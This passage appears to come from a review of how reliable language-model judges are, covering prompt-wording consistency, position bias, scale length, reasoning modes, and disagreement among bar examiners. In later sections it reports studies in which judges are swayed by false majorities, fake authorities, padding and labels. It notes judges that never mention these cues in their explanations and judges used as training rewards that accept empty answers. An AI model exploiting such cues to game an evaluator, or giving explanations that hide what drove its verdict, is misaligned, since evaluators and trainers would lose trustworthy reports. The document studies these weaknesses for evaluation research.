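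The number of grades also affects how consistent a judge looks. A judge that chose grades at random would repeat its grade half of the time with two grades and a fifth of the time with five. Counting unchanged grades therefore favours yes-or-no grading, even if in-between labels such as "partial" are no harder to repeat.

### Four wordings of each prompt

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at temperature 0: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. The judges graded news summaries and assistants' responses on 5-point scales, chat replies on 2- or 3-point scales, and generated images on 11-point scales. Each prompt came in the four versions described earlier, which differ only in typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. The graded response model estimated a single quality for each answer across all four versions.

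Choi and colleagues' first measure, prompt consistency, compares how much answers with the same grade differ in estimated quality under four wordings of the prompt. For each wording, they group the answers by grade, calculate how much estimated quality varies within each group, and average the results. They then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. For example, averages of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.42 would give about 0.16. Lower values are better, and they accept values up to 0.10.

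The second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers instead of uncertainty in the estimates:

reliability = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty)

The uncertainty is the variance that remains around each answer's estimate. The researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum.

Neither measure counts how often a grade changes. If all four wordings sorted the answers equally badly, prompt consistency would look excellent. Qwen3-30B came close to this when it judged whether chat replies were understandable: its prompt consistency was 0.03, but its reliability was only 0.53. An evaluator therefore needs both figures. Of the 98 combinations of judge and text criterion, only 15 met both limits, and none of the image combinations did.

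### Why more grade levels raise reliability

For the chat replies, Choi and colleagues repeated three of the five criteria on scales with more points, so we can compare the scales. The table gives the lowest and highest reliability among the seven judges.

| Criterion | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.34–0.53 | | | |
| Groundedness (use of the supplied facts) | 0.70–0.73 | | | |
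| Naturalness | | 0.57–0.87 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.81–0.95 |
| Coherence | | 0.79–0.86 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Engagingness | | 0.70–0.87 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Average of the three graded criteria | | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Expanding the scale from three points to five raised reliability on all three criteria, but a further increase to seven brought no consistent improvement. Choi and colleagues recommend changing the scale when reliability is low.

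However, much of the increase follows from how the measure works. Even if a judge gives each reply the same grade under all four wordings, the grade doesn't show where the reply lies within the range of quality it covers. If quality is normally distributed, reliability therefore cannot exceed the share of information that the grades keep, which was calculated earlier as 0.81 for three categories, 0.92 for five and 0.96 for seven. The measured averages of 0.80, 0.93 and 0.93 are close to those limits, so the extra categories alone could produce most of the improvement.

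The measured figures can exceed these limits when the wordings have different thresholds, because the four grades together then sort the replies more finely than one grade does. As a result, a yes-or-no judge that changed some verdicts between wordings could pass the 0.7 test, while one that never changed its verdict on a reply would fail, because the limit for two categories is about 0.64.

The low figures for understandability may also come mostly from a high pass rate rather than from the judges. A perfectly consistent yes-or-no judge would have a reliability of 0.53 if it passed about 76% of the replies and 0.34 if it passed 90%. Most chat replies are probably understandable, so a high pass rate would not be surprising. Groundedness, also a yes-or-no criterion, had much higher reliability. A 5-point scale does not guarantee high reliability, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 on the 5-point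 scale for the coherence of assistants' responses.

In their conference slides, Choi and colleagues overstate the gain in reliability. They average all five criteria for the original prompt, including the two yes-or-no ones, but only the three graded criteria for the 5-point scale, which gives an increase from 0.71 to 0.93. On the three graded criteria alone, reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.93.

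High reliability doesn't show that a judge agrees with people, because "quality" in the model is whatever the judge responds to consistently. For images, reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, among the highest in the study, yet the judges' ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings. For text, those correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5.

Longer scales also did little to keep grades consistent when the prompt's wording changed. On the three graded criteria, prompt consistency averaged 0.23 on a three-point scale, 0.20 on a five-point scale and 0.25 on a seven-point scale.

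### Whether reasoning reduces the effect of wording

Choi and colleagues also tried a more detailed rubric for the chat replies, first by itself and then with an instruction to reason. They conclude that the rubric makes judges more consistent and that reasoning improves consistency further. Their published figures (lower is better) are less favourable to reasoning when averaged over the five criteria.

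| Judge | Original prompt | Detailed rubric | Detailed rubric and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The improvement from the original prompt to the last column includes the effect of the rubric as well as any effect of reasoning. Compared with the rubric alone, adding reasoning made four judges steadier and three less steady. The average rose slightly only because of GPT-4o mini; without that judge, it would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.15. Of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion, 22 got worse with reasoning, though many changed by only 0.01 or 0.02.

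Results were also mixed on the two yes-or-no criteria. With reasoning, average reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.59 for understandability and fell from 0.71 to 0.63 for groundedness. A change in the share of replies that passed could have caused both shifts. On the 5-point scale, adding the rubric and reasoning together barely changed prompt consistency, which went from 0.20 to 0.19.

These results support writing a detailed rubric. Whether to add reasoning depends on the judge, since the instruction to reason more than halved Llama 4 Maverick's sensitivity to wording but more than doubled GPT-4o mini's.

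### Swapping the order of two answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces SAGE, a benchmark that tests pairwise judges without human grades. It has 650 questions, each with six answers. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may declare a tie. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality.

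The first measure is the share of pairs whose result changes when the two answers swap places. A judge that picks the Hulse answer when it comes first should also pick it when it comes second. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a failure.

The second measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It can detect circular preferences, which the first measure misses. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever answer comes first. The first measure is 0 because order has no effect, but no ranking fits these preferences. Reversing one pair would fix this, and that takes two changed verdicts because the judge compared each pair twice.

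The second measure adds little to the first. Every pair that fails the swap test needs at least one changed verdict, so the second measure must be at least 15 times the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 25% of hard pairs, which alone requires 3.75 changes per question, and its total was 4.08. For all thirteen judges in the main test, swap-test failures account for at least 89% of the changes needed on hard pairs. The judges' verdicts are inconsistent mostly because they change when the order of the answers changes, and much less often because they rank answers in a circle.

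Randomness explains only a small part of these failures. In a separate check of 800 pairs, each judged 20 times, SAGE's developers estimated that a new verdict would match the usual one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, randomness would cause failures on at most about 6% of the swapped pairs, but the thirteen judges failed on 25% to 57% of the hard pairs.

People did not do much better, giving inconsistent judgments on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard pairs. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while each judge model was compared only with itself.

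### Forbidding the explanation

The main SAGE prompt required an explanation before the verdict. The developers then repeated the test with a verdict-only prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed the swap test.

| Judge | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
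| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
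| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

When the judges gave no explanation, ten of them became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, seven got worse and six improved. Qwen3-30B worsened the most, with its swap failures rising by 57% and its number of required changes by 52%. DeepSeek-V3's figures fell by 25% and 26%. Excluding Qwen3-30B, the average failure rate on hard pairs rose only from 41.3% to 41.9%.

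The full results fit poorly with the view of SAGE's developers that only weaker judges need to explain their verdicts on hard pairs. Without the explanation, Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-30B, was as consistent as before, and GPT-4o mini became more consistent. DeepSeek-V3 was also less consistent than Qwen3-30B when both could explain. Two of the judges that hardly changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned without showing it even under the verdict-only prompt.

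On hard pairs from the mathematics questions, nine of the thirteen judges were more consistent without an explanation, the opposite of what the checking hypothesis predicts. DeepSeek-V3's failure rate, for example, fell from 49% to 28%. One possible reason is that both measures reward ties. A judge that declared every pair a tie would score perfectly on both, and ties are plausible here because several of the six solutions may reach the same correct result. A judge that became more consistent may therefore be comparing solutions better or no longer distinguishing between them.

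Other changes helped more predictably. Having the judge first write a rubric for each question and then use it for every pair reduced swap failures by 16%, which suggests that some inconsistency comes from applying different standards to different pairs. Raising the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120b also helped slightly.

### Examiners and judges on the same essays

Comparisons between judge models and people often assume that people agree on the right grade. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, tested this on essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and a set of judge models each graded the same 15 answers, five to each of three legal questions, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half points. The examiners and the models used the same questions, official grading rules and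 model answers.

The examiners disagreed sharply about three answers to one question. Each answer reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that justified it. The official rules allow 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not specify how to score an answer that omits the relevant section.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
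|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three judges mentioned the missing section in their justifications for all three answers, so the disagreement was about how much it mattered. For the first answer, they called the reasoning "acceptable", a category between the ones the examiners had chosen. Their grades were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave a grade near that. An evaluator who compared the judges only with the human average would rate them highly on this answer.

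Over all 15 answers, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the three judges and 0.36 among the examiners. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two graders. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so almost all of the difference between judges and examiners came from one gap in the grading rules.

Converting the published scores to pass or fail changes the comparison again. The next table counts the answers on which all three graders would have agreed at different pass marks.

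| Pass mark | Examiners unanimous | Judges unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 5 | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 6 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

With a pass mark of 5, the examiners agree more often than the judges. Many of the judges' grades lie between 4 and 6, so a difference of half a point can change the verdict. With a pass mark of 4, the judges agree about every answer because they pass them all. Judges can therefore give similar grades but inconsistent yes-or-no verdicts, and they may agree on every verdict only because the pass mark is low.

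A half-point scale doesn't guarantee finely graded scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so it was in effect a yes-or-no judge, although its written justifications were coherent.

### Accuracy or shared habit

Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the test to 26 judges from many companies. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them gave average grades of 5 or more, which the researchers count as agreeing with examiners B and C. No judge consistently matched examiner A's strict reading, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near it, with grades of 5.5, 1 and 0.5.

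The 26 judges were less tightly clustered than the first three suggest. Their averages ranged from 2.3 to 8.5, and agreement among the 22 lenient judges was 0.56 over all 15 answers. Still, the lack of strict judges is striking. If one in three graders took examiner A's view and graded independently, the chance of finding none of them in a group of 26 would be about 1 in 38,000. But three examiners are too few to establish how common that view is. If only one in ten graders held it, the chance would be about 6%.

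The judges were probably not independent, since language models learn from similar text and companies train them in similar ways. A shared habit of giving credit for a correct conclusion would produce the same cluster of scores as 26 careful, independent readings of the rules. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and accuracy has no clear meaning here because the rules don't determine the grade. The usual way of choosing a judge, which is to pick the one closest to the examiners' average, would hide the problem because it tends to reject a judge that shares the minority view.

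Researchers can use position bias to separate consistency from accuracy, because any preference based on the order of two answers is an error. A judge that consistently favours one position repeats that error, so the bias doesn't lower agreement between reruns. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that reliability analysis therefore misses systematic position bias.

Norman and colleagues looked for this combination in 21 judges, using about 541,000 pairwise judgements at temperature 0. They suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it. Position bias is how far the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position is from 0.5. For three of the judges, the table shows agreement between reruns and position bias on MT-Bench, and kappa on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct choice.

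| Judge | Agreement between reruns | Position bias | Kappa with the correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when rerun, but the answer in one position won about 69% of its comparisons instead of half. Its kappa was the third lowest of the 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable and far more accurate. Ranking these three judges by agreement between reruns would have reversed their order by accuracy.

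Consistency when the answers are swapped is a better guide to accuracy. A judge that reverses its choice when the order changes must be wrong at least once. Across SAGE's thirteen judges, the number of verdicts that needed changing had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the error rate on questions with known answers.

In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the typical judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench. Average agreement between reruns fell only from 0.943 to 0.911. Llama 3.3 70B's reversals rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

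On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement with people of 0.849 but a kappa of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third, but that level of chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw figure leaves out pairs that people considered equal. Rarely declaring ties would therefore lower a judge's kappa considerably without affecting its raw agreement.

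They recommend at least three reruns at temperature 0, a test with the order of the answers swapped, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and two benchmarks of different kinds. Pointwise grading has no order to swap, so an evaluator needs another way to find errors that the judge repeats on every run. One option is to include answers whose correct grade is known, such as one that wrongly credits Hulse and Taylor with discovering a quasar.

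## Surface cues and judges that may not reason

The order of two answers is one of many surface cues, which are features that can change a grade without affecting correctness. Researchers test other cues by adding something irrelevant to an answer and counting how many verdicts change. For example, a judge might grade "Hulse and Taylor, for discovering a quasar" with and without a note that 90% of people think it is correct. Researchers also pad answers, attach fake citations or name a famous model as the author.

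The raw count of changed verdicts can overstate a cue's effect, because some verdicts change between runs anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the changes between those two runs. If 12% of verdicts change with the cue and 5% change on a plain rerun, they attribute 7% to the cue.

It also matters which answer contains the cue. A judge that marks down long answers still reaches the right verdict if the worse answer is padded, so only padding the better answer would expose the bias.

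### Thinking mode on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking mode on and off. The judges chose the better of two responses from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with thinking off and then with it on.

| Pairs | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
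|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning problems | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking helped most on reasoning problems and, for the two larger models, on hard chat pairs, whose responses differ subtly. The smallest model did no better than guessing on hard chat, with or without thinking. For the largest, thinking changed 22.5% of the hard chat verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Thinking used 1.8 times as much computation on average. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead used about eight times as much and raised accuracy on hard chat only to 69.4%.

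The exception was safety, where a written rubric with thinking off raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 95.3% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's to 84.5%, well above what thinking achieved. The rubric defined a proper refusal and listed specific mistakes, such as refusing a harmless request. Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage as consistent across model sizes, but the smallest model scored lower with the rubric (44.0%) than with thinking (48.1%). They report no results for the rubric and thinking together.

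They then added cues to a sample of 1,000 items and measured how often the 4-billion model kept its verdict.

| Change to the prompt | All pairs, thinking off | All pairs, thinking on | Hard chat, thinking off | Hard chat, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| "90% of people" prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
| One answer has a named author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
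| One answer's author belongs to a named social group | 87.8% | 93.2% | 79.3% | 87.9% |
| An irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| A longer version of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

The "all pairs" figures for length cover only hard chat and reasoning problems. Thinking made the judge steadier on average under every cue, including swapped order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that forbidding explanations had mixed effects under swapped order. Named authors did slightly more harm with thinking on hard chat pairs, but the difference was two percentage points, which could be chance in a sample this size.

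Part of the improvement may have little to do with cues. The judge ran at a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, and the percentages aren't corrected for verdicts that would have changed on a plain rerun. Without thinking, the judge was right on only 60% of hard chat pairs, so many of its verdicts were probably close calls that almost any change could flip. The length test also padded only the worse answer, so it could miss a bias against long answers.

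The models are small, and all of them chose between two answers instead of grading one. The prompt was the same in both modes, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a prompt forbids explanations.

### False majorities and false authorities

Results for larger models are less favourable to reasoning. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a Llama model distilled from R1 with ordinary Llama 3.3. They either told the judges that most people favoured a wrong answer or supported the wrong answer with a false claim of authority. The table gives the average share of verdicts that stayed the same after these cues, with the reasoning model first in each pair. The preference items were pairs of responses, and the factual items were exam questions with ten options.

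| Judges | Majority, preferences | Majority, facts | Authority, preferences | Authority, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 77% / 67% | 88% / 81% | 90% / 91% | 80% / 55% |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 67% / 61% | 61% / 76% | 83% / 94% | 39% / 55% |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning counterpart) | 90% | 71% | 91% | 70% |

The paper concludes that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions. This holds for DeepSeek-R1, but the distilled Llama model was much less robust than ordinary Llama on these questions. On preference questions, both reasoning models resisted a false majority better than their non-reasoning counterparts, but GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did better than both.

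Chance variation affects these figures too. The distilled model's accuracy on history questions with no cue was 75% in one test and 61% in another. Choosing among ten options is also more like answering a question than grading an answer, so R1's advantage on facts may come from solving the problem.

A warning in the prompt can help a judge whether or not it reasons. Telling judges to ignore popular opinion raised their average accuracy under a false majority by 19 percentage points on one preference dataset but lowered it by 2 on chemistry questions. A general instruction to check for bias raised it by 10 points on the preference dataset and 8 on the chemistry questions.

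### Judges that write no text

Typed decision models go further than a verdict-only prompt because they produce no text, only a probability for each permitted answer. Most are language models that developers have retrained for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues gave eight of these models and seven language-model judges the same pairs of answers with the same cues. They called a judge biased if they were confident that the cue caused a wrong reaction on more than 5% of prompts, after subtracting ordinary variation.

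The order of the answers biased all eight decision models, a claimed majority biased five, and the names of the supposed authors biased three. None of these cues biased the five language-model judges from 2026, which wrote a short explanation before the verdict. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 6 of 100 verdicts because of a claimed majority, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27.

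The missing explanation is only one possible cause. The decision models also differ in their training, the form of the request and how the researchers read the verdict, and the experiment can't separate these factors. Judges with explanations also didn't do better on every cue. Padding the better answer biased all five of the 2026 judges but only three of the eight decision models, because the 2026 judges penalize long answers.

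Subtracting the verdict changes that occur on reruns alters the comparison, because most decision models almost never change a verdict on a rerun. With the subtraction, the typical decision model was more robust than the typical 2026 judge in only three of eleven tests, but it would have looked more robust in eight without it.

### Reasoning inside the graded answer

The system under evaluation can also include reasoning in its answer, which may persuade a judge that is not allowed to reason itself.

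Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* with verdict-only prompts that allowed two replies, "certain" if the judge was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The judges had no reference answer and saw either the final answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. The table covers 500 factual questions for each answering model and gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the published error rates.

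| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B, reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the weak judge but helped two of the strong ones recognize wrong answers. The strong judges also rejected more correct answers when they could see the reasoning. Claude rejected 9% of them when the reasoning was hidden and 44% when it was visible. DeepSeek's reasoning misled every judge, probably because it was well organized and plausible even when it led to a wrong answer.

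Reasoning in an answer can be real evidence as well as a surface cue. On easy school mathematics, Qwen3-8B rejected 24% of correct answers when it saw only the result, and almost none when it saw the working. But on 140 harder problems, half of them answered correctly, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of wrong answers without the working and 84% with it. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 1% to 9%.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek's from 24% to 1%, although about 45% of the answers were correct. The final answers hadn't changed, so these judges were responding to both how well the reasoning read and whether the answer was right.

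The judges in this experiment could not write out their own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing it out would have protected them. When only the result matters, an evaluator can avoid the problem by removing the system's reasoning before grading. That isn't possible for a proof, because the reasoning is the answer.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges' explanations mention the cues that affect their verdicts, which could help an evaluator catch bias. Six judges chose between two answers with false labels, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the labels.

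On explanations of factual topics, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B referred to them in 57% of its reasons on factual topics, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. A date can sensibly count in judging a scientific explanation, which may be out of date, but it has little bearing on the quality of a story. Judges also favoured answers labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM", and almost never mentioned the labels.

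These prompts asked for the score before the reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. The result is good evidence that an explanation written after a verdict is a poor way to check whether surface cues influenced that verdict. The result doesn't show what effect reasoning before the verdict would have.

Wang, Lou and colleagues found reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-R1 first assessed the answers independently, then noticed the claimed majority and gradually changed its standards until they supported the majority's choice. This is some evidence that reasoning first, which gives a judge a chance to dismiss a cue, can also lead it to justify following the cue.

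*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which changing an irrelevant label should change neither the judge's ranking nor its explanation. Checking the explanation alone would miss most of the bias that Marioriyad and colleagues found. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports the same problem in judges of recorded speech, whose explanations often repeated general phrases from the rubric without mentioning the change in the sound.

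### How a cue acts on each scale

A cue that slightly raises a judge's assessment of every answer affects graded scores and binary verdicts differently. Suppose padding raises each assessment by 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. If the judge reports exact scores, every score rises by 0.2, or 2% of the scale. If it reports only pass or fail, the verdict changes only for answers that were less than 0.2 below the pass mark.

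| Pass mark | Pass rate without padding | Pass rate with padding | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 1.4% |

The binary judge is less robust than it looks from the share of verdicts that stay the same (at least 96%), because each verdict that changes moves across the whole scale. With a pass mark of 6, the system's average result rises by four percentage points, twice as much as under graded scoring. The binary average moves less than the graded one only when few answers are near the pass mark, as with a mark of 9.

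Counting how many grades change would make the binary judge look better, as it does in tests of consistency. If the graded judge rounded to whole numbers, padding would change about 20% of its grades by one point each, while changing 4% of the binary judge's verdicts at a pass mark of 6.

Neither scale can distinguish padding from quality. A real improvement of 0.2 in the answers would raise the graded average and the pass rate by exactly as much as padding does. On most answers, a binary verdict hides small improvements as well as small effects of cues.

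Some cues have much larger effects than 0.2. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven judges scored answers from 1 to 10 without reasoning. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24, even with two kinds that tended to lower scores excluded. The same imbalance appeared when the prompt asked for reasoning.

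Adding a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. Without the note, its scores averaged 5.84, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the scores followed a bell curve and the pass mark were 6, the note would change roughly a third of all answers from a pass to a fail. A binary scale therefore offers little protection against a strong cue.

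Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would add one cue to a set of answers and grade them with both a yes-or-no prompt and a graded prompt. The closest evidence comes from the decision models, whose probabilities show how near each verdict was to changing. For most cues, Lukassen and colleagues found that 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of confidence.

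For four kinds of cue, including claimed majorities and fake citations, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. The verdict flipped about as often. Using the probability as a score would therefore record a cue's effect even when the verdict doesn't change.

Two cues, an emotional tone and a fake citation, flipped even confident verdicts when either was added to the better answer. The emotional rewrite lowered the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be justified, because the two answers were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which the rewrite could have reduced. Marking down a fake citation may also be reasonable.

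Comparisons of single scores with choices between two answers also fit the threshold account, because a judge choosing between two nearly equal answers is always close to the threshold. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an assertive, wordy or flattering style flipped choices more often than it changed scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge scored paired responses an average of only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale and another scored them 0.36 points apart, yet their choices between the same responses often changed on a rerun.

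But a cue can affect a judge's preferences even when its scores stay stable. One speech judge in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* gave louder recordings the same average score as the originals but chose the louder ones in 59% of direct comparisons. Its scores were too coarse to register the preference. These studies compare scores with choices between two answers, so they don't show how a cue would affect a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer.

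Developers also use binary verdicts as rewards when training other models. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges used this way sometimes marked answers with no content as correct, and that asking the judges to reason did not reliably prevent it.
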